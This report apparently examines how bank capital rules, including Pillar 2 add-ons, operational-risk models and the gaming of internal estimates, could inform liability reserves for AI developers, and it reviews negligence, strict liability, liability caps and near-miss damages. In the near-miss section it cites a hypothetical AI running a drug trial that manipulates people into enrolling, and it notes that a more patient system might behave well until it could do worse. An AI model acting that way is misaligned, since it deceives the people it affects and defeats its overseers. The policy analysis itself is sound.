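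The supervisors still need a figure for conduct risk. This is the part most like AI liability, because it consists mostly of conduct and legal losses. The Prudential Regulation Authority relies mainly on judgement to set the figure. Supervisors look at the bank's largest conduct losses over five years, its expected annual loss, and scenarios covering a shorter period. They may also run the three estimates on conduct data where they think it appropriate. The figure covers misconduct that nobody yet knows about. The regulator generally deals with known cases through a separate buffer. If the supervisors decide on €0.5 billion, the total for operational risk is €1.5 billion, the same as the bank's own figure.

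The regulator relies on formulas least for operational risk, the bank risk that most resembles AI liability, so its approach is little help to anyone hoping to borrow a formula. It explains that operational losses are unusually fat-tailed and that data are scarce, especially for conduct risk. It says its three estimates "do not overcome these fundamental problems", but defends them as a simple, transparent and consistent way to assess different banks.

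Calling the method "transparent" overstates how much the Prudential Regulation Authority discloses. Respondents to the consultation asked for the Pareto distributions and shape parameters, but the regulator refused to publish any predetermined parameters or loss data. It said that publishing them could undermine banks' responsibility to make independent assessments and lead them to rely too much on its numbers. The same concern presumably explains why it warned against copying its method.

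The concern is reasonable. If banks knew *α*, many would probably use it, and supervisors would learn little from seeing their own assumption repeated. But banks can't challenge a parameter they haven't seen. The regulator does publish the price falls it uses for loans to indebted companies, and one respondent objected that they did not suit all such loans. The regulator confirmed that banks could use more detailed figures if historical evidence supported them. An AI regulator would also have to choose whether to publish its parameter, and it would have even less evidence for the number it picked.

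### The add-on for the invented bank

Suppose the supervisors accept the bank's own figure for every risk. They set the add-on one risk at a time:

| € billion | Pillar 1 formulas | Bank's own figures | Add-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 6.3 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Market risk | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Operational risk | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Interest-rate risk on ordinary lending | none | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Pension risk | none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
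| Total | 8.0 | 9.5 | 2.3 |

The bank must now have €10.3 billion of capital, even though its supervisors agreed with every number in its €9.5 billion assessment. The totals differ because the formulas require €0.8 billion more for credit risk than the bank estimates, and supervisors do not let the bank use that excess to cover its other risks.

The Prudential Regulation Authority does not accept that Pillar 1 requires too much capital for standard lending. It will consider a surplus only if the bank has "robust and compelling evidence" that its loans are unusual, and then only when setting the add-on for credit risk, which in this case is already zero. The bank could fairly complain that it has to hold €0.8 billion of capital against risk it does not have. But banks have an incentive to look for places where the formulas are too strict, and if supervisors accepted every such claim, the add-ons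 for other risks could disappear.

Once the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has a figure, it normally invites the bank to apply for the requirement to be imposed. If the bank disagrees, the two sides discuss the figure, and the PRA can then use its legal powers to impose it anyway.

The add-on equals 2.3% of the bank's risk-weighted assets, which is fairly typical. According to the ECB's *Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP* (2025), binding add-ons for the euro area's largest banks average about 2.1%, with a median of about 2.25%. The ECB reaches its figures differently. Its supervisors score each bank from 1 (low risk) to 4 (high risk), both overall and on elements such as governance and credit risk. In 2025 the average overall score was 2.5, and none of the 105 banks received a 1.

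For requirements that apply from 2027, the ECB is tying add-ons more closely to the scores for individual risks. KPMG's *Reforming add-ons* explains that a score of 2 on one element allows supervisors to add between 0.10% and 0.25% of risk-weighted assets, which would be €100 million to €250 million for the invented bank. Supervisors then add up the amounts for all the elements, so the total might differ from €2.3 billion.

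Supervisors who use scores still exercise judgement. Oprica and Bobeică (2026), in *The role of judgement in supervisory scores and additional capital requirements*, found that euro-area supervisors adjust the weights of a score's components to reflect qualitative information, which smooths out changes in the overall score. Three-quarters of banks kept the same overall score in 2025. This stability probably suits a bank whose business changes slowly, but an AI developer's smoothed score could be out of date when it matters most, just before the release of a much more capable model.

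Other countries balance rules and discretion differently. Sonbul Iskender and colleagues report that the United States bases extra requirements for large banks on stress tests, while Indonesia links them to supervisory ratings. Sweden publishes methods for risks that are common, recurring and material, and has dealt with others case by case. Iskender and colleagues note that fixed charges for particular risks are clearer for banks but may miss risks that are new or hard to quantify. Sweden's mixture looks the most promising for AI, since a regulator could publish methods for the harms it understands and assess the rest case by case.

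### Requirements, buffers and what happens below them

The bank must meet the €10.3 billion minimum at all times. Above that, it builds up buffers in normal times so that it can absorb losses in bad ones. The table assumes the bank receives the euro area's average supervisory guidance of 1.1%, and leaves out buffers that depend on the bank's size or the credit cycle.

| Layer | € billion | Running total | If the bank's capital falls below the running total |
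|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar 1 minimum | 8.0 | 8.0 | Breach of the minimum that applies to all banks |
| Add-on | 2.3 | 10.3 | Breach of the bank's own binding requirement |
| Capital conservation buffer | 2.5 | 12.8 | Automatic limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses |
| Supervisory guidance | 1.1 | 13.9 | Closer supervision and a plan to rebuild capital |

The bank has €14 billion of regulatory capital, which covers every layer of the requirement with €0.1 billion to spare. By its own economic calculation, it had €1.9 billion to spare.

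If it loses €1 billion, it falls below the guidance, which in Britain is called the PRA buffer, but this is not a breach. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to use the buffer under stress, though not in the ordinary course of business. The bank should notify the regulator as early as possible, explaining what has gone wrong, how much of the buffer it will use, and how and when it will restore it. If the regulator finds the explanation or the plan unsatisfactory, it can require the bank to raise capital.

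After a loss of €2 billion, the bank is also below the top of the capital conservation buffer, so automatic limits apply to what it can pay out, and they tighten as capital falls. The Basel Committee introduced this buffer because many banks kept paying dividends and bonuses during the 2008 crisis despite large losses.

A loss of €4 billion leaves €10 billion, which is less than the binding requirement. The bank must tell the regulator as soon as it can and explain how it will raise capital or reduce its risks. The regulator will investigate whether the bank still meets the basic conditions for operating, although a shortfall does not automatically mean that it has failed them. The bank's assets are still worth far more than its debts. Supervisors want to act while there is capital left to protect, but they can do so only if losses arrive slowly enough, and a single catastrophe might cause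 losses too quickly for anyone to step in.

Supervisors set guidance mainly by estimating how much capital a bank would lose in a severe but plausible crisis. Average guidance in the euro area fell from 1.3% to 1.1% for 2026. The ECB linked the fall to high profits in 2024, which cushioned the losses in its stress test. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority may also increase a bank's buffer if its governance or risk management is significantly weak. The increase can be up to 40% of the part of the bank's requirement that it must meet with common equity. For the invented bank, this could be about €2.3 billion, as much as the entire add-on. The increase ends when the bank fixes the problem, so managers have a strong reason to fix it. A similar increase in an AI developer's reserve requirement could make poor safety practices expensive even if nobody could estimate how much harm they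 might cause.

Supervisors can do more than require extra capital. Sonbul Iskender and colleagues list several other tools, including restricting a bank's current business and forbidding new activities or acquisitions. In June, the EU's banking authority published revised guidelines that apply from January 2027 (EBA, 2026). They add a framework for escalating such measures and link them more closely to what supervisors find. For an AI developer, a supervisor's power to delay a new model might matter more than the size of the capital add-on.

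The public sees only part of this. A British bank publishes its total requirement, but the Prudential Regulation Authority expects it to keep the breakdown by risk and the size of its PRA buffer confidential unless the law requires disclosure. The ECB publishes each large bank's add-on if the bank consents, and most do. Outsiders could learn that the invented bank needs €10.3 billion, but not how much of that its supervisors want for lawsuits.

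## What happened when banks modelled their own rare losses

Basel II gave banks three ways to calculate their Pillar 1 requirement for operational risk. The simplest was 15% of average annual gross income, and the second applied percentages that varied by line of business. Under the third, the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA), a bank could use its own model if its supervisor approved. The model's figure then became the bank's legal minimum, which goes further than an ICAAP. American regulators required their largest banks to use the AMA. The AMA is probably the best evidence of what happens when firms set their own requirement for rare, very large losses, including legal claims.

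The Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019) sets a 1-in-1,000-year standard but prescribes no particular model. A bank must use at least five years of its own losses, losses at other banks, experts' scenarios, and factors that describe its controls and business environment. A bank with few losses and a fat tail can give more weight to scenarios and controls. According to Shevchenko and Peters's *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II* (2013), the Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA) were meant to encourage banks to invest in managing operational risks. Banks that used the AMA could expect a lower capital requirement than the simpler formulas gave.

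### Combining frequency and severity

Most banks adopted a method from insurance called the loss distribution approach. A bank sorts its losses into groups, such as fraud by outsiders in retail banking. For each group it estimates two distributions, one for the number of losses in a year and one for the size of each loss. The year's total is:

*Z = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N*

*N* is the number of losses in a year and each *X* is the size of one loss. A computer draws a value for *N*, say 12, then draws 12 sizes and adds them up. It repeats this for 100,000 simulated years, and the hundredth-largest total is roughly the 1-in-1,000-year loss. The bank then adds up the figures for all its groups and, if its supervisor agrees, subtracts something for diversification.

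The number of losses is fairly easy to model and has little effect on the result. The sizes matter much more, because one enormous loss usually accounts for most of a terrible year. Suppose a bank has ten losses a year in some group, or 10,000 losses in 1,000 years. Its 1-in-1,000-year total will then be close to its 1-in-10,000 single loss. In general, when the tail is fat, the annual total at probability *q* is close to the single loss at probability:

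*p = 1 − (1 − q) / E[N]*

where *E[N]* is the average number of losses a year. With *q* at 99.9% and ten losses a year, *p* is 99.99%. The more losses a bank has each year, the further into the tail it has to look.

### How much data this takes

Shevchenko and Peters calculated how many losses a bank would need to estimate the 99.9th percentile of single losses directly from its records. They assumed a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve, with a spread (*σ*) of 2. The bank would need 140,986 losses to estimate the percentile to within 10%. With 1,000 losses, the margin of error would be 118% of the percentile.

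The advanced measurement approach (AMA) requires banks to estimate their total annual loss, which is harder still. For a bank with ten losses a year, the same accuracy requires about a million losses, or 100,000 years of records. Banks can pool their data, but even then they have too few losses. The largest pool had about 350,000 losses from 65 firms, spread over every kind of business and event (Ames, Schuermann and Scott, *Bank Capital for Operational Risk*, 2015).

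Banks therefore had to fit a curve to the losses they had recorded and extend it far beyond them. The table shows how a small error in estimating *σ* affects that extrapolation for a bank with ten losses a year, half of them above €100,000, when the true *σ* is 2.

| Estimated *σ* | Approximate 1-in-1,000-year loss (€ million) |
|---|---|
| 1.8 | 81 |
| 2.0 (the true value) | 170 |
| 2.2 | 358 |

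A 10% error in *σ* roughly halves or doubles the capital estimate. Guessing too high adds €188 million, while guessing too low removes only €89 million. If a bank is equally likely to make either mistake, its average estimate will be about €219 million, which is more than it needs.

*Estimating Operational Risk Capital with Greater Accuracy, Precision, and Robustness* (Opdyke, 2014) found this bias in simulations. In one example the true capital need was $391 million, but 1,000 estimates from simulated data averaged $640 million, with a standard deviation of more than $834 million. Conditions were ideal, since every loss was independent and came from the same distribution. Opdyke, who ran operational risk modelling at GE Capital, thought a better estimator could remove most of the bias. That estimator also made the estimates more precise, though no estimator can supply the missing data.

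In *Challenges and pitfalls in measuring operational risk from loss data*, Cope, Mignola and colleagues examined whether banks could meet the 99.9% standard with the internal and external data available. They called many of the problems "insurmountable" and recommended changing the rules.

### Why the figures were unstable

Ames and colleagues fitted a lognormal distribution to one group of losses at a real American bank, which they disguised. Many different pairs of parameters fitted almost equally well. Depending on the pair, the bank needed $500 million, $1 billion or $5 billion of capital, and there was no good reason in the data to prefer any of them.

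One new loss could therefore change a bank's capital requirement substantially. Discarding extreme values, as statisticians often do to stabilize an estimate, would remove the most informative data. Switching to another family of curves can also change the estimate, according to *On the Selection of Loss Severity Distributions to Model Operational Risk* (2021). The requirement also depended on how the bank categorized a loss. If a bank's traders rigged an interest rate, the bank might record the fine as internal fraud or as an improper business practice. The fine could have no visible effect on the requirement in one category and cause a huge increase in the other.

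Some of the instability came from other banks' losses. After regulators fined banks for rigging LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, the fines entered the shared databases without names or descriptions. A bank's capital requirement could rise even if it had never helped to set LIBOR, and the bank could not easily prove that the fines were irrelevant to it. AI developers would probably have to pool their incident records too, and they would need to include enough detail to show which other developers could have a similar incident.

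American supervisors distrusted scenarios and control factors because banks could bias them in their own favour. Bankers generally believed supervisors would let this information raise a capital requirement but never lower it. A bank that suffered a fraud and then fixed the cause could end up with a higher requirement, because the loss stayed in the data and the fix did not count. This undermined one of the main purposes of the AMA, to reward better controls.

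In mid-2014, operational risk accounted for a median of 24% of risk-weighted assets at eight large American banks. The average was 13% in 2012 at 16 large banks in Europe, Australia and Canada, where legal liability was lower. Ames and colleagues suspect that the American models were simply more conservative. They aren't disinterested, however, because Scott worked on the paper as a consultant to State Street, which had the highest share of the eight, at 32%.

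### The mortgage claims

Legal claims are a small share of banks' operational losses by number but a very large share by value. In American data for 1999 to 2004 that Shevchenko and Peters reproduce, the category covering duties to clients, faulty products and improper business practices accounted for 9% of losses by number and 80% by value.

The models usually assumed that each loss was independent of the others. If a bank expects ten independent claims a year, the chance of more than 21 in one year is below one in 1,000. But before the 2008 crisis, many American lenders approved mortgages carelessly, and this one practice later produced a great many claims. The models also treated the number and size of claims as unrelated, although the same carelessness could increase both.

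One settlement between American states and five large mortgage servicers came to $25 billion. The penalties of all kinds that American regulators imposed on financial institutions rose from $31.3 billion in 2012 to $61.7 billion in 2014. It is harder to say how far any particular bank's model fell short without the bank's figure from before the crisis. But the assumption of independence was plainly wrong, and better estimates of *σ* would not have fixed it.

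An AI developer could make the same mistake if it modelled each customer's claim separately. Thousands of customers may use the same AI model, so one flaw could harm many of them at once.

### The formula that replaced the models

In March 2016, the Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* proposed removing the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA). The committee had reviewed banks' models and found them complex and hard to compare. It thought the range of methods had made banks' capital requirements more variable and reduced confidence in capital ratios generally. It adopted a standard formula in 2017, after changing some details of the proposal.

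The proposal starts with a figure *B*, which depends on the size of a bank's business. It then adjusts this for *L*, a multiple of the bank's average annual losses over ten years, with extra weight for losses above €10 million and €100 million. For all but small banks, the requirement in millions of euros is:

*110 + (B − 110) × ln(e − 1 + L / B)*

If *B* and *L* are both €1,000 million, the logarithm equals 1 and the bank needs €1,000 million in capital. If its losses double, it needs about €1,280 million. If it had no losses for ten years, it would still need about €590 million. The formula is stable because past losses have a limited effect on the result and because it does not estimate a 1-in-1,000-year loss.

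Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016), in *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach*, thought the proposed formula sacrificed too much accuracy. Capital requirements for two banks of similar size at opposite extremes of risk would differ by at most 50% under the formula, but could differ by a factor of more than 30 under an internal model. They found that the capital the formula required could cover anything from a 1-in-100-year loss to a 1-in-a-million-year loss or beyond. They also complained that the formula broke the link between what managers do and how much capital the bank needs.

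All three had also worked on the earlier study that called the problems insurmountable, and by now worked for Intesa Sanpaolo and Credit Suisse. Their simulations favour internal models somewhat, because they fitted the losses with the same lognormal and Poisson distributions that had generated them, and a real bank doesn't know which distributions its losses follow. Still, they have a point about managers' incentives. A size-based charge on AI developers would be hard to manipulate, but two developers with the same revenue would pay about the same even if only one took safety seriously.

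### When banks gain from a low estimate

Operational risk models are hard to test for deliberate understatement because the losses are rare. Banks also use their own models for credit risk, where researchers can compare the estimates with what happened to thousands of borrowers.

Under Basel II, a bank could estimate each borrower's probability of default in the next year, and a lower estimate meant a lower capital requirement. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied how this worked in Germany between 2008 and 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 chose to use models. These banks moved their loans to the model-based system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. They also estimated default probabilities for the loans they had not yet moved, but those estimates did not affect their capital requirements.

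| Loans by the 45 banks | Estimate affects capital | Estimate does not affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, range over the years | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks reported less risk on loans where a lower estimate reduced the capital they had to hold, although those borrowers defaulted more often. They also charged these borrowers higher interest, which suggests that someone at the banks knew the loans were risky. Behn and colleagues calculated that if the banks had used actual default rates, their required capital for these loans would have been €34.7 billion (76%) higher.

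The two groups of loans might differ in other ways, so the researchers also looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks at once. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year, but so far only one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement. The estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower, which cut the requirement for a typical borrower by 12.5% to 17.5%.

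The gap between estimates and defaults was larger where banks had more to gain. Banks with less capital to spare also reported lower risk for the same company than better-capitalised banks did. A surprise recession is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, especially as estimates for these banks' other loans were roughly right or slightly too high.

The pattern also does not look like simple fraud, and Behn and colleagues say their paper is not about fraud. Banks did not cut their estimates for existing customers when a portfolio switched over. The understatement was worse for loans made in the year after the reform than in the year before. The researchers compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

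Supervisors had examined and approved all of these models. The approved models were better than the others at ranking borrowers by their likelihood of default, but they underestimated the overall level of risk. A regulator that tested only whether an AI developer had ranked its dangers sensibly could miss the same problem.

### Different banks, same loan

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found similar behaviour in American data. When several banks share a large loan, each reports its own estimate of the borrower's probability of default. The study covered 15 banks and 14,870 loans from 2010 to 2013, and compared each bank's estimate with the median for the same loan in the same quarter. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median, while another's averaged 69% above it.

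Banks with less capital tended to report less risk. For each percentage point lower a bank's capital ratio was, its estimate of a borrower's probability of default was about 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole portfolios, the gap between low-capital and high-capital banks reached about one percentage point. Cutting an estimate from 1.5% to 0.8% reduces the risk weight on a typical loan from 90% to 75%.

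The link between low capital and low risk estimates remained when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself at different times, which suggests that banks with little capital aren't simply more relaxed about risk. The link was stronger for large loans and for loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less. These banks' estimates also explained the interest rates they charged less well. The study compares banks with one another and not with actual defaults, so it can't show which banks were right.

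Some of the disagreement between banks' risk estimates is honest. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) also found that nine large American banks gave very different estimates for the same loans, but only a few banks were consistently high or low. In *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, disagreement comes partly from differences between credit models, as well as from banks' incentives and private information. A single low estimate is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, though a pattern of low estimates from firms that badly need them is much stronger evidence.

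### What survived in Pillar 2

The work banks did for the AMA still had some value after the AMA ended. Ames and colleagues argue that scenario exercises are a good way to find weaknesses, because experts discussing a possible loss often notice how to prevent it. A bank that imagines a rogue trader might discover that nobody checks trades after hours, and it can fix that without knowing whether the loss would be €1 billion or €5 billion. *Basel Committee to consult on scrapping op risk modelling*, a report in the trade publication Risk.net, notes that supervisors and the industry agreed that collecting loss data and modelling risks improved risk management, even while they questioned the capital figures. This is informed opinion, though, and a comparison of losses at banks that did and did not do this work would be stronger evidence.

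Banks kept many of their models and began using them for Pillar 2, Risk.net reported in *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA*. In *CP12/25* (2025), Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority planned to replace every Pillar 1 method for operational risk with the new formula. It would keep its existing Pillar 2 method and add clearer expectations for scenarios. British supervisors still use judgement in Pillar 2, but a bank cannot use its model to lower the Pillar 1 minimum.

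This division depends on supervisors using their discretion. In *Easing capital rules will require banks to rediscover self-discipline*, an opinion piece on the latest American proposals, Maya worries that banks will neglect their particular operational risks if better risk management no longer lowers their capital requirement and supervisors also pull back.

None of these studies shows whether Pillar 2 add-ons make banks safer. Supervisors give larger add-ons to banks they consider riskier, so those banks might fail more often even if the add-ons help. A good test would compare similar banks that received different add-ons for reasons unrelated to their risk. The German study does show that banks respond to capital requirements. Banks that adopted models needed less capital as a result, and they increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks. An add-on might therefore restrain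 a bank's growth. But it would also leave the bank with less spare capital, and banks with less spare capital reported lower risk.

### What this implies for a self-assessed figure

Scarce data on rare losses makes it easier for a firm to act on its incentive to hold less capital. When estimates of $500 million, $1 billion and $5 billion all fit the data, the firm can choose $500 million without lying. A reviewer who checks its assumptions one at a time may find each of them defensible. An AI developer that has had no catastrophic losses would have even more room to choose, so a rule should not let the developer's own model alone determine the size of its reserve.

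Ames and colleagues suggest two ways to limit the choice. The regulator could fix the shape of the tail for everyone and let each bank's data determine the scale, much as British supervisors now do with *α* in one of their estimates. Or banks could estimate a less extreme loss, such as the 1-in-20-year loss, and multiply it by a number the regulator sets. Either change would make results steadier and easier to compare. But if the regulator's number were wrong, every firm's requirement would be wrong in the same direction.

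A minimum reserve based on a simple measure, such as revenue or computing power, would stop an AI developer from using its own model to justify holding no reserve. The developer's own assessment could then raise the requirement. But if the assessment could only raise it, developers would have a reason to hide their worst scenarios, so the regulator would also need to reward disclosure, perhaps by giving credit for safeguards it has tested. The clearest evidence of bias came from comparing different banks' estimates for the same borrower, so the regulator could ask every developer, and outside experts with no reserve to fund, to estimate the damages from the same scenario.

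## Deciding which AI harms the reserve must cover

Two developers could agree on how a terrorist might use a model to spread a virus and on how many people would die, yet estimate very different damages. What a developer owes depends on who can sue, what they must prove and who else shares the liability. The first step in designing a reserve is therefore to answer these legal questions.

### What a victim must prove

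An American victim's clearest route to compensation is a negligence claim, which requires proof that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues that developers can meet this standard too easily, because courts ask how a defendant carried out an activity and seldom whether the activity was worth its risks. After a car accident, a court considers whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether they needed such a large car. Suppose a developer runs all the standard tests before releasing a model, and somebody then gets around the model's safeguards to run a massive scam. Weil thinks the developer would probably not be liable, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak.

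Plaintiffs are also suing under product liability, which focuses on whether the product was defective. Three suits filed against OpenAI in San Francisco in October 2026 allege product liability, negligence and wrongful death, according to *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (Gibson, 2026).

European law is clearer on this point. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The victim must prove damage, a defect (the product is less safe than people are entitled to expect) and a causal link between them. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or causal link that the victim has shown to be likely, and the developer can try to rebut that presumption.

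The directive has large gaps in its coverage of catastrophes. Only people, not companies, can claim, and damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes doesn't count. A developer also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could matter a great deal for a model with a dangerous tendency that no existing test can detect. Countries can depart from it. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude the defence while Germany keeps it for most products, so a developer could owe compensation in Finland for a failure that creates no liability in Germany.

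By Reed Smith's count, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law by late summer 2026. The German parliament followed in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

The EU had also planned to make negligence claims over AI easier, but the Commission officially withdrew that proposal in October 2025 (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*). A parliamentary committee voted overwhelmingly not to contest the decision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*). Such claims now depend on each country's own law, as the law firm Baker McKenzie points out.

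### Causation, misuse and contracts

If an attacker used textbooks, a published paper and two companies' models to learn how to make a virus, victims could win damages from one of the companies only by showing that its model made a difference. The best evidence would be records of the attacker's conversations with the model, and the developer controls those records. If the attacker had downloaded the model and run it privately, there might be no records.

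Developers can also argue that they are not responsible for somebody else's crime. A woman is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI replies that it could not have foreseen the attack and had no duty to alert anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This argument may be harder to make in the case described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, where the chatbot allegedly wrote a user a personalised plan for killing her husband. A competent terrorist would presumably hide the purpose of their questions, so a lawsuit by victims of a biological attack might be more like the Florida case.

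In the EU, a third party's crime does not reduce what a developer owes if a defect in its product also contributed to the harm. But the victim still has to prove the defect, and a court might not call a model defective just because a determined expert tricked it.

Contracts add further uncertainty. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, says in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that developers use them to push liability onto smaller companies that can't test or fix the underlying model. A contract can't bind a stranger who catches a virus, but it can limit what a customer recovers for its own losses and require the customer to reimburse the developer for damages paid to others. The developer can collect only what the customer can pay. A start-up with $2 million can't cover a $5 billion judgment, so the developer should not reduce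 its reserve because of that start-up's promise to reimburse it.

### Large expected harm, small reserve

The catastrophe in the earlier example has a 1% chance of happening each year and would do $500 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $5 billion a year. Let *p* be the annual chance of the catastrophe and *v* the chance that a court then orders the developer to pay. If all the claims succeed or fail together, the annual chance of a judgment is *p × v*. If this is below 0.001, the 1-in-1,000-year loss from court awards is zero.

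Suppose victims have a 25% chance of proving that the developer was careless and, if they do, a 30% chance of proving that the carelessness caused the attack. Then *v* is 7.5%. Under strict liability, they would only have to prove that the model caused the attack. Suppose they have a 60% chance of doing so. These figures are invented.

| Liability rule | Annual chance of a judgment | Expected damages ($ billion a year) | 1-in-1,000-year damages ($ billion) |
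|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 0.075% | 0.375 | 0 |
| Strict liability | 0.6% | 3.0 | 500 |
| Strict liability capped at $200 billion | 0.6% | 1.2 | 200 |

The model is equally dangerous in every row. Under a negligence rule, a developer could faithfully follow the banks' 1-in-1,000-year standard and still conclude that it needs no reserve for a catastrophe with a 1% annual chance.

If a developer honestly told its regulator that it would probably lose in court, victims' lawyers might also obtain the document one day. A rule could avoid this by requiring every developer to assume that it will be liable for certain harms. Banks similarly list each risk before counting their hedges. But if courts would not award damages for those harms, the reserve would not help victims unless lawmakers also gave them a claim on it.

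### Strict liability for catastrophes

The FRONTIER Act, the main American federal bill on frontier AI, would require large developers to publish safety plans and undergo audits, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for most breaches, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The summary mentions neither compensation for victims nor a reserve. Fines might even reduce the money available for victims' claims. The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

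The bill would stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, but would preserve generally applicable laws. Ordinary negligence and product liability claims should therefore remain available. A state law making frontier developers strictly liable would probably also be allowed, since liability is not among the barred subjects. A state might have more trouble requiring outside audits of developers' reserve calculations.

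The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill from July 2026, is a template for such a state law. It treats the development of frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite, which makes the developer strictly liable. It applies when a model causes at least one of the following:

- 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to 500 people
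- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage

A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously. Contracts that make other companies cover its liability under the bill would be void. If a developer released a model's weights, the files that let anyone run the model, it would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years, including those involving modified versions.

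As drafted, one state's law would apply if the model was available in that state, even if the harm happened elsewhere. Under its thresholds, the developer would be strictly liable to all the victims' families if an attack killed 100 people, but if it killed 99 and met none of the other tests, the families would have to rely on existing law.

Developers who build on each other's work would be jointly liable. Suppose one company trains a model, another modifies it, and the result does $40 billion of harm, for which the first company is a quarter responsible. Victims could collect the whole $40 billion from the first company, which would then have to recover $30 billion from the second. If the second is bankrupt, the first loses that $30 billion. A cautious regulator might make both reserve the full amount, tying up $80 billion to cover a $40 billion loss.

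The model bill does not require developers to hold funds or buy insurance, so a developer worth $50 billion would still be unable to pay a $500 billion judgment in full. It also exempts passive investors, so victims could not use the bill to collect the shortfall from them.

### One liable party, up to a limit

Another approach is to adapt the rules for nuclear accidents. American law caps liability for a nuclear accident, and nuclear liability regimes typically channel claims to the plant's operator, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes similar rules for AI. The developer would be strictly liable for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have, nobody else would be liable, and the law would cap the total. Trout would also require insurance.

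Exclusive liability would simplify the reserve. Only one company would need to have money ready for each model, and insurers would not face claims from the same event against a developer, a cloud provider and a thousand customers. The model bill moves only partly toward exclusive liability, because it leaves victims free to sue those other companies under existing law. An exclusive rule would need to name a single developer when several had worked on the model, and it would remove customers' liability even when they had been careless.

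Trout points out that bankruptcy already limits what developers can lose, so a cap is less generous to them than it looks. A developer worth $50 billion that has to insure up to $200 billion would pay for more of its risk than it does today. Trout thinks that a cap much above $200 billion would produce little extra care and would mainly discourage companies from developing AI, but offers the $200 billion figure only as an example.

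Halving the chance of the $500 billion catastrophe is worth $2.5 billion to society, but a developer with $200 billion at stake saves only $1 billion, so it will not spend more than that. This gap matters only if some useful safety measures cost between $1 billion and $2.5 billion, which nobody seems to have studied. If the activity is dangerous enough, a liability rule may be right to discourage it.

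Weil objects that a cap makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims. Weil argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so they can rely on safety rules to prevent accidents, but that they can't do this for frontier AI, which makes the threat of damages more important. A single EU country would also find it difficult to introduce a cap, because the product liability directive forbids national laws from limiting what a liable company owes an injured person.

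### Damages for near misses

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. Weil proposes making developers pay before such a catastrophe happens, through extra damages when a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse.

In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers, so it manipulates people into joining. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. The court would add damages for the risk of a larger disaster, because neither the drug company nor the developer wanted the system to deceive anyone, and a more patient system might have behaved well until it could do something far worse.

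If near misses are *n* times as common as a disaster that would cause harm *H*, each should carry extra damages of about *H / n*. The system works only if the developer and its insurers can pay this amount. If they have $50 billion available, the extra damages could account for a disaster of up to $50 trillion when there are 1,000 near misses for every disaster, but only $500 billion when there are ten.

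Near-miss damages would also make the reserve account for some very rare disasters. A 1-in-10,000-year disaster does not affect the size of a reserve set to cover a 1-in-1,000-year loss. But if there are 100 near misses for each such disaster, a near miss is a 1-in-100-year event, and the developer has to reserve for the damages. Paying those damages could leave less for victims of a later catastrophe, so the regulator would have to decide how quickly the developer must rebuild its reserve.

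Courts would struggle to estimate *H* and *n* for something that has never happened. Developers might also prevent small failures without making disasters less likely. In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil accepted this objection and suggested that the extra damages should depend on how much reducing the small harm would also reduce the large one. That seems right in principle, but courts would have to measure a relationship that AI researchers themselves don't understand well.

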